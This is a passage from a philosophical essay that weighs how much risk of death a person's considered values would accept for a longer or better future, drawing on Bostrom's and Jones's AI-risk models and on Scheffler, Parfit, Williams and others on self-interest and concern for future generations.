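A patient can also postpone the operation until surgeons get better at it. Suppose the risk is p today and falls at a rate k. Each further year of waiting gives her that year of life. It also lowers the risk by kp, which is worth kp/m1 expected years. Against this, she has a chance m0 of dying before the operation, which would cost her the (1 − p)/m1 years she could expect from it. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

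1 + kp/m1 > m0(1 − p)/m1

Multiplying by m1 and rearranging shows that she should wait until the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + k). If the risk isn't falling, k is zero and the threshold is 97%, as before.

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, k is about 0.105. She should go ahead once the risk reaches 0.0243/0.130, or about 19%, which takes a little over nine years. She has a 21% chance of dying while she waits, but waiting still raises her chance of reaching the long life from 50% to 64%, and her expected lifespan from 700 years to about 910. So even though she would accept a risk of up to 97% if the choice were now or never, she should turn down a 50% risk today because she can wait.

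Bostrom points out that slow progress and very fast progress both shorten the wait. If the 50% risk falls by only 1% a year, she should go ahead immediately, because the risk would fall too little to justify the years of exposure. If it halves every year, she should wait about four years and accept a risk of 3%. When the risk is only 2%, as it is for Ruth, waiting is worthwhile only if the risk falls by about 70% a year or more.

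The right moment also depends on how much life a person has left. Someone who expects to live five more years should accept the 50% risk today, while someone who expects to live 60 more should wait nearly 13 years. Bostrom infers that the old, the sick and people whose lives are hard have an interest in accepting the risk early, because they have less to lose.

Assuming a constant yearly chance of death makes waiting look more dangerous than it is for healthy people. The woman has a 2.5% chance of dying next year under this assumption, but most people who can expect to live 40 more years have a far smaller chance, because most of their risk comes in old age. If she were certain to live exactly 40 more years, and the treatment would still work at the end of them, she would maximise her lifespan by waiting until the last moment, when the treatment's risk would have fallen from 50% to below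 1%. Real people are somewhere between these two models, so waiting much longer than nine years could easily be in their considered self-interest.

Discounting can lengthen or shorten the wait. If life afterwards is no better than life now, a 3% discount lengthens the wait in the example from about nine years to 11, because the distant centuries count for less and the danger is immediate. If life afterwards is ten times as good, the same discount shortens the wait from nine years to four, because an impatient person wants the better life soon. Improving the future even more has little further effect, because once the gain is very large, only the chance of reaching it matters, and rushing can lower that chance.

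The case for accepting the risk also depends on whether people could live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom imagines that medicine is about to slow ageing by 90% without it. People could then wait 50 years for a safer launch with no more risk of dying than they now face in less than ten. The go/no-go threshold also falls, because the woman has more to lose. If she could expect 700 years without the gamble, her threshold for a chance at 1,400 would be 50%.

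In his later models, the risk falls at different speeds in different periods. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after a sufficiently capable AI system exists, because researchers can then study the actual system, so he often finds it best to pause at that point for months or a few years. He also adds tests, which a system with a 10% risk of catastrophe passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time. A single pass barely distinguishes these two systems, but a system with a 95% risk will usually fail. A person in this position should go ahead after enough passes and wait after failures, rather than fix a date in advance.

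### A richer life and a longer one

Bostrom's thresholds are high mainly because his better future is so much longer. The economist Charles Jones found very different thresholds for a gamble that mostly makes people richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper later published in a journal, Jones asks how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for faster economic growth. His calculation treats a 10% chance that everyone dies like the certain death of 10% of people, since each person faces the same 10% risk either way. It can therefore serve as a model of self-interest, though many people would object to treating the two alike when others are exposed to the risk.

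In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption, because a 1% chance of losing ten years' consumption would cancel out a gain of 10% of one year's consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption, so the risk is initially worth taking. As people get richer, further consumption means less to them and life becomes more valuable by comparison, so eventually they should stop.

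How soon they should stop depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, they should run the AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer, at a total risk of 33%. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer at a total risk of 4%. If γ is 3, they should stop when the total risk reaches 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they shouldn't start at all for any of these values of γ.

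His second model has a single risk at the start, followed by growth of 10% a year instead of 2%. He then supposes that AI also cuts the yearly chance of death from 1% to 0.5%, which extends life expectancy from 100 years to 200. He repeats both calculations for a "singularity", in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. The table gives the highest acceptable risk in each case.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer life | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer life |
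|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite wealth would be worth only a 7% risk because, when γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a year of life. With γ = 2 and a year of life worth six times consumption, an average American today is at 6 on a scale that ends at 7. Infinite wealth could add only one point, and ordinary growth would add part of that anyway.

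This ceiling doesn't apply to longer life. Jones explains that reductions in mortality are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, because both affect the chance of being alive. With his 1% discount rate and no extra growth, halving the yearly chance of death would justify a 25% risk of extinction. The discounted version of Bostrom's formula gives the same figure: 1 − (0.005 + 0.01)/(0.01 + 0.01). So the two agree about what longer life is worth when they make the same assumptions about its length and the discount rate. Both use γ for "relative risk aversion", but Bostrom's γ describes how the value of added years diminishes, while Jones's describes how the value of added consumption does. The same person could have a high γ for one and a low γ for the other.

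A later paper, *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), estimates that a benevolent planner would tolerate far less risk of immediate extinction in exchange for faster growth. When γ is 2, the tolerable risk ranges from about 0.1 to 1.3 in 100,000, depending on the growth and discount rates, and is below 1 in 100,000 in most cases. Jones's 4.9% for the same γ is thousands of times higher.

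Neither Growiec and Prettner's figure nor Jones's 4.9% counts gains in lifespan, so the gap between them comes mostly from the value each model gives to being alive. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the minimum a person needs to survive, and they treat life at that minimum as no better than death. Their results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times the minimum. With γ = 2, people today already have 99.998% of the well-being that any amount of consumption could bring. Even limitless growth could add only the remaining 0.002%, so it can justify only a tiny risk.

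Their model values a year of life at about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's. At a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% a year, using Jones's value in their model raises the tolerable risk from about 1 in 100,000 to about 8%.

We can check which value is closer to how people live. Imagine a woman who consumes $40,000 a year, has 40 years left, and can pay to remove a one-in-a-million chance of dying today. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption to her, she should pay about 24 cents a year for the rest of her life, or roughly $10 in total. If it is worth 47,000 years of consumption, she should give up 4.5% of her consumption every year, about $1,800, to remove the same risk. A person with those values would avoid almost every car journey. Most people show no sign of valuing life that highly, so the threshold of 1 in 100,000 is weak evidence about anyone's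 considered self-interest.

Growiec and Prettner warn that their calibration is uncertain, because nobody knows whether a person's attitude to spreading consumption over time also determines how much risk of extinction humanity should accept. They also ask what a planner should do on everyone's behalf, and a planner may have reasons for caution that a person risking only their own life doesn't have.

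Growiec and Prettner's other results show how much γ matters within a single model. With a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, the tolerable risk is about 0.001% when γ is 2, 0.28% when it is 1.5 and 45% when it is 1. (Their text gives the figure for 1.5 as 0.0028%, but their table lists a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) When γ is 0.7, any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable. They chose these four values to cover the range of reasonable estimates in the empirical literature, and they prefer values above 1 because most of those estimates are above 1.

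### What information could correct

Idealisation would give everyone the same threshold if it gave everyone the same parameters, but only some of the parameters are matters of fact. These include the risk itself, the rate at which it is falling, the chance of dying in an ordinary year and the length of life the better future would bring. Joan was mistaken about a number of this kind, and an idealised person would have the best available estimates of them all.

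Even the best estimates may be very uncertain, and how much that uncertainty matters depends on a person's preferences. Suppose the new medicine has a 10% chance of giving her 1,400 years and a 90% chance of giving her only 60. If she values all years equally, her threshold is 79%, largely because of the small chance of the long life. If she values years according to the curve 1 − exp(−L/40), her threshold is 21%, and learning that the long life was certain would raise it only to 37%.

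A person's discount rate reflects errors as well as preferences. A woman may discount distant years because she might not be alive to enjoy them. That is reasonable in ordinary life, but these models already include the chance of dying separately, so discounting for it as well counts it twice. She may also keep putting the decision off. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to go in but hesitates because the water is cold. A constant discount rate could explain the swimmer's reluctance only if it were about 50% a minute, and nobody plans a life that way. Careful thought would probably correct both habits.

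A mild preference for the near future is harder to dismiss. Vivid information might weaken it, as it might for the young smoker who can't take the prospect of being 60 seriously. But a person could picture the distant years as clearly as the near ones and still care somewhat less about them. Harsanyi would have thought that sensible.

The belief that added years have diminishing value can also rest on an error. Bostrom discusses the idea that a life is like a cup that is full at about 70, so further years add little. He suspects that people who find this idea attractive are thinking of old age as it is now, with its illness, loneliness and loss of independence. If so, they misunderstand the offer, which is for years of youthful health. Some people will understand the offer and still doubt that they would want centuries of life, and more facts about medicine may not change their minds.

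How good her later years would be depends partly on facts about the better future, such as whether she would be healthy, free and among friends, however hard these are to predict. It also depends on what she cares about, since that determines whether such a life would be twice as good as her present one or only slightly better. Similarly, γ, which describes how much she would get out of extra consumption, depends on both fact and value. She could be wrong about it, since people misjudge how much they will enjoy being rich, but two well-informed people could also differ.

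For a risk as low as 2%, most of these differences don't matter. Every threshold for 60 or 1,400 years in the first table is far above 2%, and so are all of Jones's thresholds that include longer life. Refusing a 2% risk could be in a person's interest if the better future offered only wealth, since Jones's threshold for fast growth is 1.9% when γ is 3, and Growiec and Prettner's are lower still when γ is 1.5 or 2. Refusing might also make sense if the risk were about to fall very quickly.

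Refusing an offer of 1,400 healthy years is in a person's self-interest only if her values are unusual. If the lifespans were fixed and her quality of life did not improve, she would have to discount the future by nearly 10% a year before 40 years were as good as a 98% chance of 1,400. Half the value of her life would then lie in the next seven years, whichever lifespan she had. Some people may value their lives this way, but someone who saves for retirement or exercises to stay well at 70 probably does not. If Ruth does these things, her refusal must come from love for her family or from an extra weight she gives to the worst outcome. The models in this debate leave out love for family, and they represent caution only by making additional years or consumption worth progressively less.

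## The view that considered concern for humanity would accept the risk

Someone who cared only about their own lifespan would never risk their life for a future that only other people will enjoy. So anyone who thinks a person's considered values would endorse the risk has to say that the person cares enough about those other people to take it. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that most of us already care about the survival of humanity far more than we realise. Other philosophers expect reflection to weaken people's special concern for themselves, so that strangers matter more to them by comparison.

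### An asteroid and a world without births

In *The Afterlife*, the lectures that became *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) uses "afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after one's own death. He asks us to suppose that we will each live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth 30 days after we die. He expects few people to be indifferent just because they won't be there. If he is right, people care about things they will never experience. He also doubts that many would decide whether to welcome the asteroid by weighing the joy it would end against the suffering it would end. He infers that people want more than the best overall consequences.

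The news would also change how people live before they die. A cancer researcher might lose interest in her work, since a cure could be decades away and would help people only briefly. Engineers, political activists and novelists who write for later readers might feel the same, and fewer people would want children. Yet cancer researchers now work cheerfully on cures they may not live to see, so the prospect of everyone else dying would make their work seem pointless in a way that the prospect of their own deaths doesn't.

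The asteroid would kill the people we love, which might be enough to explain the dismay. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity has become infertile and nobody has given birth for over 25 years. Nobody has to die early in this case, and the world differs from ours only in that no new people will be born. Scheffler still expects apathy, despair and a widespread loss of confidence in the value of what people do, perhaps even in music and good food. In a later essay, *The Importance of the Afterlife. Seriously*, he suggests that even a tycoon devoted to his own glory might find his ambitions pointless.

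Everyone now alive will soon be dead in the real world too, yet we treat this as normal and would consider the infertile world a catastrophe. Scheffler concludes that the existence of future strangers "matters more to us than our own survival" and the survival of the people we love.

He doubts some less flattering explanations. He doesn't think people in the infertile world would just be reacting to a disappointed expectation, because a generation that grew up knowing it was the last would, he thinks, lack confidence from the start. Nor does he think they would just be afraid that nobody will look after them in old age, because he finds it hard to believe that nursing robots would make them calm about the end of humanity. He offers all of this as conjecture about his own attitudes and those of anyone who shares them, and only surveys could show how many people do.

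### Apples and oranges

In the infertile world, everyone now alive will die and nobody will replace them. Scheffler compares this with our own world, where everyone now alive will die but new generations will follow. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, objects that horror at the infertile world cannot show which is worse, the deaths or the absence of new generations. To find out which we care about more, we would also have to consider a world in which people now alive live on indefinitely and no new generations follow.

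Hiller illustrates the mistake with a traveller who sets out across a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Either kind of fruit is enough to keep her alive. Suppose having both is worth 110 to her, only the oranges 100, and neither 0. If the apples go bad, she loses 10, and if she then loses the oranges, she loses another 100. It would be wrong to conclude that the oranges were worth ten times as much as the apples. Having only the apples could also be worth 100, in which case losing the oranges first would have made the apples look ten times as valuable.

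He gives similar made-up values to the possible futures of humanity.

| | New generations follow | No new generations |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive live on indefinitely | 11,000 | Not known |
| People now alive live normal lifespans | 10,000 | 100 |

Giving up indefinite life reduces total value by 1,000, and then losing all future generations reduces it by another 9,900. The missing number is the value of living indefinitely without successors. If the values of the two goods simply added up, it would be 1,100, and future generations would matter far more to us than our own indefinite survival. But if the goods are partial substitutes, so that having one makes the other matter less, it could be 10,500. People would then rather live indefinitely without successors than live normal lifespans with them, which has a value of 10,000. James's novel doesn't show which number is right.

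One might reply that fruit is only a means of staying alive, so one kind can replace another, while people matter for their own sake. Hiller answers that future people are replaceable too, since nobody mourns when one set of possible people comes to exist instead of another set who would have been just as happy. This answer is weaker than the rest of his argument, because swapping some future strangers for others is very different from having no future people at all. But Hiller doesn't have to prove that the values fail to add up, since Scheffler's conclusion requires that they do and Scheffler hasn't shown it.

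In one of the fairer comparisons Hiller proposes, humanity has known for generations that it will become infertile, and a benevolent deity offers a choice. People now alive can either live on indefinitely without successors or live normal lifespans and have successors. Hiller suspects that many people, perhaps most, would choose the long life, though he admits this is also a conjecture. He adds that we may be calm about death only because we have known about it since childhood, and that some campaigners for longer life do regard death as a catastrophe.

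His objection has less force when the woman has no prospect of a longer life. She is then like a traveller who never had any apples and so has good reason to guard her oranges. Hiller considers a similar reply and answers that, at a deeper level, we may still care much more about people now alive. That may be so, but a considered value can depend on a person's circumstances. A widow may, without making a mistake, value her friends more because her husband has died. The objection has more force in the enjoyed outcome, where the prospect of living for centuries might make successors matter less to the woman.

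### Needing a future and dying for one

Scheffler's two stories are also limited as evidence about the gamble because everyone's lifespan in them is fixed, so nobody has to give up a day of life for the future. The stories show how much people might depend on humanity's survival, which Scheffler distinguishes from how much they would do to secure it.

What we value may even depend less on humanity's future than Scheffler thinks. According to the review of *Death and the Afterlife* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Susan Wolf argued that people facing extinction would be badly shaken at first but could "snap out of it", since they would still have time to create beauty, gain wisdom and help one another. If careful thought would dispel their despair, the despair is a poor guide to their considered values. In Scheffler's defence, some of the loss would survive careful thought,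 because a cure for cancer would help very few people if humanity were about to end. A person could also recover her spirits and still think the end of humanity was terrible. Wolf gives us good reason to doubt that most of what we value depends on the future, but not that the future matters to us.

Writing in Boston Review, Mark Johnston objected to inferring what we care about most from what we depend on. Without the Big Bang nothing would matter to anyone, but nobody cares more about the Big Bang than about their children. Scheffler had a reply in his lectures, which was that humanity's survival, unlike the oxygen we breathe, also matters to us in its own right, and that its imminent end would give us a reason to lose interest in our work. This is a fair answer, but it leaves open how much humanity's survival matters in its own right, and we can't infer that from the amount of despair in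 an infertile world.

Johnston offers another explanation for our different reactions. We love people as mortals and have partly come to terms with their dying in old age, but we don't think of humanity as having a familiar lifespan. He proposes a more even test, in which everyone you care about is in a prison that someone will bomb in an hour. You can free them to live out their lives, but after they have all died naturally, a doomsday device will wipe out humanity. To stop numbers from deciding the choice, he imagines that the people you care about make up half of humanity and are infertile. If they die now, the other half will restore the population in four generations and last for three more. Johnston doesn't know what he would choose, and he suspects that people would flatter themselves when guessing what they would choose.

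Scheffler describes one choice in which a person's own life is at stake. You can die sooner and have humanity survive long after you, or live longer as the only human being left on earth. He would choose the first without hesitation, but he says it would be misleading to call this altruism, because he would rather die along with everybody else than live on alone. Niko Kolodny, who edited the book, suggested a variant in which the second option is to live to old age among other people, with humanity perishing when you do. Someone who would still choose to die sooner must have a reason besides avoiding loneliness.

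In Kolodny's variant, though, your children might be among those who perish. We can remove that complication by using the infertility from James's novel instead. Suppose the woman can either die ten years early or live her remaining 40 years in a world where nobody will ever have another child. If she would give up the ten years, values all her years equally, and has no special attitude to risk, she should also accept a 25% chance of dying now to prevent the infertility, since 25% of 40 years is ten.

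Even then, she would be saving humanity from having no future at all. If she refuses to risk her life for a future that is merely better, humanity will carry on as before and her work will still have a point. Scheffler thinks we need humanity to last for a long and indefinite time after we die, but not forever. Johnston points out that a few generations might be enough for our own peace of mind. He also finds a future without any worthwhile lives at least as demoralising as no future, so the argument might support risking one's life to prevent a terrible future, but it gives much less support to doing so to make a good future longer or better.

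### Seeing oneself from outside

People who don't care enough about the future to die for it might care more after reflection. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a ghostly version of himself that can leave his body and travel anywhere in space and time with unlimited patience. It starts with his values, including his wish for status, and isn't much more intelligent than he is. It may take a special interest in his life at first, but he expects it to become more and more interested in everyone else, because from that distance he is clearly one creature among many. He trusts this perspective, and if the ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen.

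A woman who looked at her choice this way might, for the first time, picture a morning in the better future as clearly as one of her own. Any procedure that corrects a person's information should at least enable her to do this.

In an exchange with Carlsmith, the writer Wei Dai said he saw no reason to imagine his idealised self as detached unless some fact about what we ought to do required it. Carlsmith doesn't claim there is such a fact. He thinks it is up to each person how to idealise themselves, so he has no grounds for saying that someone who declines to consult a detached version of themselves is making a mistake.

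Wei Dai's question is hard to answer because the ghost differs from the woman in more than what it knows. It has no body, cannot die and has nobody waiting for it at home. Self-concern is mostly about these things, so we would expect a ghost to worry less about the woman's death than she does. If we call its judgment her considered value, we have built selflessness into the idealised self, just as we would by describing her as benevolent.

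Detachment alone doesn't favour strangers, either. To a sufficiently detached observer, every individual life looks small, including the lives of people in the better future, and a still more detached observer might find people no more interesting than stars. The ghost would recommend the gamble only if it still cared about people but no longer cared especially about the person whose body it left. Some people would endorse that combination of values, but someone with all the same facts could reject it.

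The ghost is more useful as an adviser whose advice the woman can test once she is back in her own life. If she still sees strangers' lives as vividly a year later, and is glad that she does, there is good reason to count her concern for them as a considered value. But she might still be moved and wish that she weren't. Hiller retells a story about Abraham Lincoln, who stopped his coach to rescue some struggling pigs and said he did it only because it would otherwise have bothered him all day. The philosopher Joel Feinberg replied that it wouldn't have bothered Lincoln unless he cared about the pigs. Hiller adds that if Lincoln would happily have taken a pill to remove the feeling, he didn't value the pigs at a deeper level. If the woman would take such a pill for her feelings about future people, she should not risk her life because of those feelings.

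### What survival consists in

Derek Parfit tried to weaken self-concern in a different way in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by examining what it is for a person to survive. Suppose surgeons transplant each half of a woman's brain into a different body, and two people wake up with her memories and character. They can't both be her, since they are two people, and neither has a better claim to be her than the other. But it would be odd for her to think this as bad as death. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is the psychological connection between a person now and a person later, through memory, intention and character, rather than identity. This connection comes in degrees, so a woman of 40 is much more closely connected to herself next week than to herself at 80.

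If this is all that survival involves, the boundary between her future and other people's lives is less deep than it seems. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes Parfit as trying to dissolve the "glass tunnel" that separates each individual from others. Scheffler thinks personal survival already matters to us less than we suppose, whereas Parfit thought it might come to matter less once we understood it. According to the same review, Scheffler finds it "incredible" to deny the existence of a personal, egocentric subject and considers the fear of death reasonable.

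If the woman accepted Parfit's argument, she would be more willing to risk her life for other people but much less willing to risk it for a longer life of her own. Suppose she discounts each later year of her life by 5% because her connection to it is weaker. Her remaining 40 years then count for only about 17, so she needs less than half as much concern for others to justify the same risk. But if she would live to enjoy the better future herself, her 1,400 years there count for only 20, and her risk threshold falls from 97% to about 14%.

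However, caring less about her later self doesn't mean that she cares more about strangers. A reader of Parfit's book might take up smoking because she cares less about her future health, but Parfit's conclusion also includes greater concern for other people.

Henry Sidgwick held that the good of one person is no more important than the good of any other from what he called the point of view of the universe. But he also thought it reasonable for a person to care specially about her own good, because she is a separate individual, and he never reconciled the two views. More recently, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have tried to settle the conflict by appealing to evolution. Natural selection would have led our ancestors to believe in the special importance of their own interests whether or not it was true. It is much less likely to have produced a belief in impartial concern for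 strangers, so they think that belief is more trustworthy.

Their argument may undermine the theory that self-interest is rational, but most people who want to live don't hold that theory. Evolution can explain why a mother loves her children without showing that her love is a mistake, and Scheffler similarly says that such an explanation wouldn't show that it isn't really love. For those who think a considered self could refuse the risk, the central issue is whether reflection should leave such attachments in place.

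### How much concern a risk requires

Suppose these arguments succeed to some extent, and the woman gives a year of a stranger's life some fraction w of the weight she gives a year of her own. Let B be the number of good years that other people gain on average if she takes the risk. If she is risk-neutral, she should accept when w × B is at least 40p, her own average loss in years. Her risk threshold is therefore wB/40, capped at 100%. The table shows the smallest w that would justify each risk.

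| Risk of death | Her average loss | w if others gain 1 year | w if others gain 1,000 years | w if others gain 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8 years | 0.8 | 1/1,250 | 1/1,250,000 |
| 10% | 4 years | 4 | 1/250 | 1/250,000 |
| 50% | 20 years | 20 | 1/50 | 1/50,000 |
| 100% | 40 years | 40 | 1/25 | 1/25,000 |

Even slight concern for strangers would justify a large risk if the whole future depended on her, but volunteers are rarely in that position. In a medical trial, someone else could usually take her place, and the treatment might fail anyway. If a million extra years of life are at stake and she has a one in a million chance of making the difference, B is only 1. She would have to care about strangers almost as much as herself to accept a 2% risk, and four times as much as herself to accept 10%. On a person-affecting view, B is even smaller if some of those years belong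 to people who would not otherwise exist.

Her concern may also fail to grow in proportion to the number of people who benefit. Scheffler's account suggests this, since he doubts that people who care about humanity's survival arrive at their concern by doing sums. A simpler way to measure her concern is to ask how many of her remaining years she would give up for certain in exchange for the better future. If she would give up two of her 40 remaining years, however many people that future contains, then the highest risk of death she would accept is 2/40, or 5%. A 2% risk would shorten her life by about ten months on average, which many people might be willing to give up. Far fewer would give up 20 years, the average loss from a 50% risk.

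Someone who fully adopted Sidgwick's impartial viewpoint would have w = 1. She should then accept certain death if other people would gain more than 40 years of life in total, unless she could do more for others by staying alive. If her work would have added one year to strangers' lives for every year she lived, her death would result in the loss of 80 years of life instead of 40, and her threshold would be half as high.

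None of this gives her a duty to take the risk. The number w measures how much she cares about strangers, and a person can care deeply about something without being obliged to die for it. Someone who loves a forest and gives money to protect it does nothing wrong by refusing to give her life for it. Scheffler says we have reasons to help future generations because of how much they matter to us, in addition to any obligations we have towards them. His examples are action on climate change and nuclear proliferation, which seldom requires anyone to die.

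A woman whose considered values favour a 2% risk has a good reason to volunteer. Showing that she has a duty to volunteer would take a further premise, such as that morality requires each of us to do the most good whatever the personal sacrifice. Sidgwick's impartial viewpoint might support that premise, but neither Scheffler's argument nor Carlsmith's ghost example does. If she stays at home because she is afraid, she has failed to act on her own values, but without that premise she hasn't necessarily wronged anyone.

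## The view that a considered self could refuse

Ruth knows the risk is 2%. She refuses the gamble because she loves her family and thinks that risk is too high, not because she is afraid. Anyone who defends this as her considered view has to explain how she could still hold it after learning everything relevant and thinking about it as well as anyone could.

### What a person lives for

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that death is bad for us because it prevents us from getting things we want. Gorman's *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited* reconstructs this argument from several of his papers. Not every desire gives us a reason to live. Wanting to eat whenever she is hungry, for example, doesn't give someone a reason to stay alive. Williams called such desires conditional, because she has them only on the assumption that she will be alive. A categorical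 desire, such as the wish to look after her child, can settle whether she wants to be alive. Most people have many categorical desires, and Williams thought someone would have to lose all or most of them before life lost its meaning.

On this account, years of life are valuable for what a person can do with them. Ruth's next 15 years matter to her because she will spend them bringing up two children. The offer of 1,400 years matters to her only if it serves something she wants, and she may not want anything that takes that long. Better information might give her a new desire, such as meeting her great-great-grandchildren. If it doesn't, her refusal doesn't rest on a miscalculation.

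Ruth's project gives her a weaker reason to refuse than it first seems to. Suppose she has a 0.15% chance of dying in each of the next 15 years. If she refuses the gamble, she has a 2.2% chance of dying before her children grow up. If she accepts, she faces the 2% risk at once, but better medicine then cuts her yearly risk to 0.07%, for a total of 3.0%. The difference is less than one percentage point, but the extra risk comes while the children are youngest. The time they can expect to spend without her before they grow up rises from about two months to four and a half. That is a real loss, and she could reasonably refuse to accept it in exchange for centuries she has no use for. If she does want those centuries, her refusal is harder to defend.

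### Permission to put one's own life first

Scheffler argued in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) that morality permits each of us to give our own interests more weight than other people's. A person may decline to do the most good if she would lose too much by doing it, compared with what others would gain. On this view, the woman who refuses to risk her life for other people's better future may not be making a moral mistake.

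For this permission to cover refusing a 2% risk when others stand to gain a million years, she would have to count each year of her own life as equal to at least 1.25 million of theirs. Scheffler didn't fix the multiplier, but any fixed multiplier is too small if the future is large enough. The prerogative also only permits her to refuse, and a woman who cares deeply about strangers could have it and never want to use it.

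Williams might not have been satisfied with a permission. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, much of his work is about how moral theory can avoid alienating people from their deepest values and projects. Marshall (2025) argues that Williams objected to impartial morality because it alienates people from their own ethical judgements about what gives their lives meaning, and that Scheffler was wrong to read him as complaining mainly that it demands too much. If we tell Ruth that she is morally excused for staying with her children, we miss that she thinks she ought to stay.

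A life can also be admirable without being as moral as possible. Wolf (1982), in *Moral Saints*, defined a moral saint as someone whose every action is as morally good as possible, and was glad that neither she nor the people she cared about most were saints. She argued that extreme moral virtue leaves little room for other kinds of virtue, since someone who spends all their time feeding the hungry has none left to play the oboe or read Victorian novels. Sider, in *Wolf on Moral Saints*, calls this the "crowding out" criticism.

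A single operation with a 2% risk of death wouldn't crowd out anything else in the woman's life if she survived it. Wolf's argument bears more on a policy of accepting every such risk that would do enough good. If the woman took one a year for 35 years, she would have about an even chance of dying, and she could hardly plan a life around anything else. She can reject that policy on reflection without objecting to the first operation.

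Adams (1984), in *Saints*, questions whether even a utilitarian has to want people to live like Wolf's saints. Many people may do the most good by putting their greatest efforts into their own happiness and perfection, and a utilitarian could then call them as morally worthy as possible. This argument might excuse the woman from many sacrifices, but not from one that would do far more good than staying at home.

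Sidgwick's failure to reconcile self-interest with the general good raises a deeper doubt about what reason can settle. In *The Methods of Ethics*, he allowed that the two could never conflict if God rewarded everyone who served the general good, but he didn't think ethics alone could prove that God does. If they do conflict, he concluded, reason is divided against itself, and the choice depends on which non-rational impulses are stronger.

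If Sidgwick was right, a more intelligent woman would be no closer to knowing whether to risk her life for other people's future. She would see the claims of self-interest and the general good more clearly, but would find nothing further to rank them. Two such women could choose differently without either reasoning badly. This is a strong defence of refusing when the better future would be for others. It does little to defend refusing in Ruth's case, because she would enjoy the better future herself and her own interest probably favours accepting. She is moved by love for four or five particular people, which Sidgwick's two principles leave out because it is neither self-interest nor concern for the general good.

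### People whose lives we cannot picture

A woman who would risk her life for strangers today might still refuse to do so for strangers in the remote future. In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener offers two reasons for caring less about these future strangers. Neither depends on distance in time, which he thinks doesn't matter in itself. If the universe froze tonight for a thousand years without anyone noticing, you would have no less reason to buy your partner a birthday present for tomorrow. His reasons also don't depend on our closer ties with people alive now, since we should care considerably even about a contemporary with whom we have no ties.

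His first reason concerns authenticity. He imagines Leah, a Zen teacher who admits to herself that she finds meditation tedious and has never felt the clarity of mind she recommends to her pupils. Her life is inauthentic because she acts on a value she doesn't appreciate. To appreciate a value, Riedener thinks, we must be able to grasp what makes the thing good and respond to it. Someone who has lost her sense of taste cannot do this with a delicious soup.

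He then makes two assumptions that he admits are controversial. He assumes that a good life consists at least partly of objective goods such as friendship and achievement, and that the lives of far-future people will be radically different from ours. In a million years, for example, people might enjoy "schmusic", in which performers move magnets around an audience that can sense magnetic fields. We can't appreciate schmusic, and we can't even guess what people will have instead. Anyone who acts for their sake therefore has to care about their welfare in the abstract, without any idea what it consists of, whereas when we help people now, we know roughly what makes their lives good.

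But people often support goods they can't appreciate, and this isn't obviously wrong. A grandmother who hates her grandson's music may still pay for his lessons, and nobody would compare her to Leah. Riedener could answer that she loves the boy, whereas nobody loves a particular person who might live in a million years. His argument is also weaker if the good is simply pleasure or the absence of pain. He concedes that we could care authentically about far-future pleasure, and we know what agony is like whoever suffers it.

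His second reason concerns meaning. Egan donates sperm, and Djamila devotedly raises the resulting child, Imani. Imani has a very good life, but it seems absurd for Egan to claim that it gives his own life as much meaning as it gives Djamila's. Riedener explains that Imani's friendships, her environmentalism and her love of the accordion reflect Djamila's character and efforts, and hardly reflect Egan's. Someone whose actions help people a million years from now is in a position like Egan's, because countless later events will shape those people's lives and far outweigh what she contributed.

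The obvious objection is that the numbers are too large for authenticity and meaning to matter. If the future could contain 10²⁴ people, a one in a billion chance of affecting them amounts to affecting 10¹⁵ people on average. Even if each counts a hundred thousand times less than a person alive today, together they count as much as ten billion people alive today. Riedener replies that a life devoted entirely to goods one could neither understand nor directly influence would be alienated however many people it helped, so authenticity and meaning don't work as a discount on each future person. At some point, Riedener argues, the people around us should come first.

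This answer supports refusing to reorganise one's whole life around the far future. It is less clear whether it supports refusing a single gamble, because Riedener accepts that considerable action for the far future would not spoil a life, and he thinks we should probably do much more than we do. But a fatal risk is unusual, since a woman who dies has given all her remaining years to that one cause. A 2% risk of death might be a tolerable part of a life she mostly devotes to people she knows, while a 50% risk looks much more like the life he warns against. If the better future would arrive within a couple of hundred years, his argument hardly applies, because he counts people living then as contemporaries.

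Others would defend the refusal by denying that it lets anyone down. On a person-affecting view, if the woman refuses and some happy people never come to exist, nobody has lost anything. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued that we have reason to make people happy but not to create happy people. Many people share this view, and few couples think they have wronged the children they decided not to have.

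However, the same reasoning excuses things most people wouldn't want to excuse. Large changes to the future also change who meets whom and which children they have, so the people in a worse future would mostly not have existed in the better one. If their lives are still worth living, a strict defender of this view has to say that we did nothing bad by leaving them the worse future. Parfit, who made this problem famous, thought it made no moral difference that they would be different people. Someone who agrees with him can't justify her refusal by claiming that nobody is worse off. That claim also doesn't apply if the people who would benefit are already alive, as in many medical trials.

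### Turning down centuries of life

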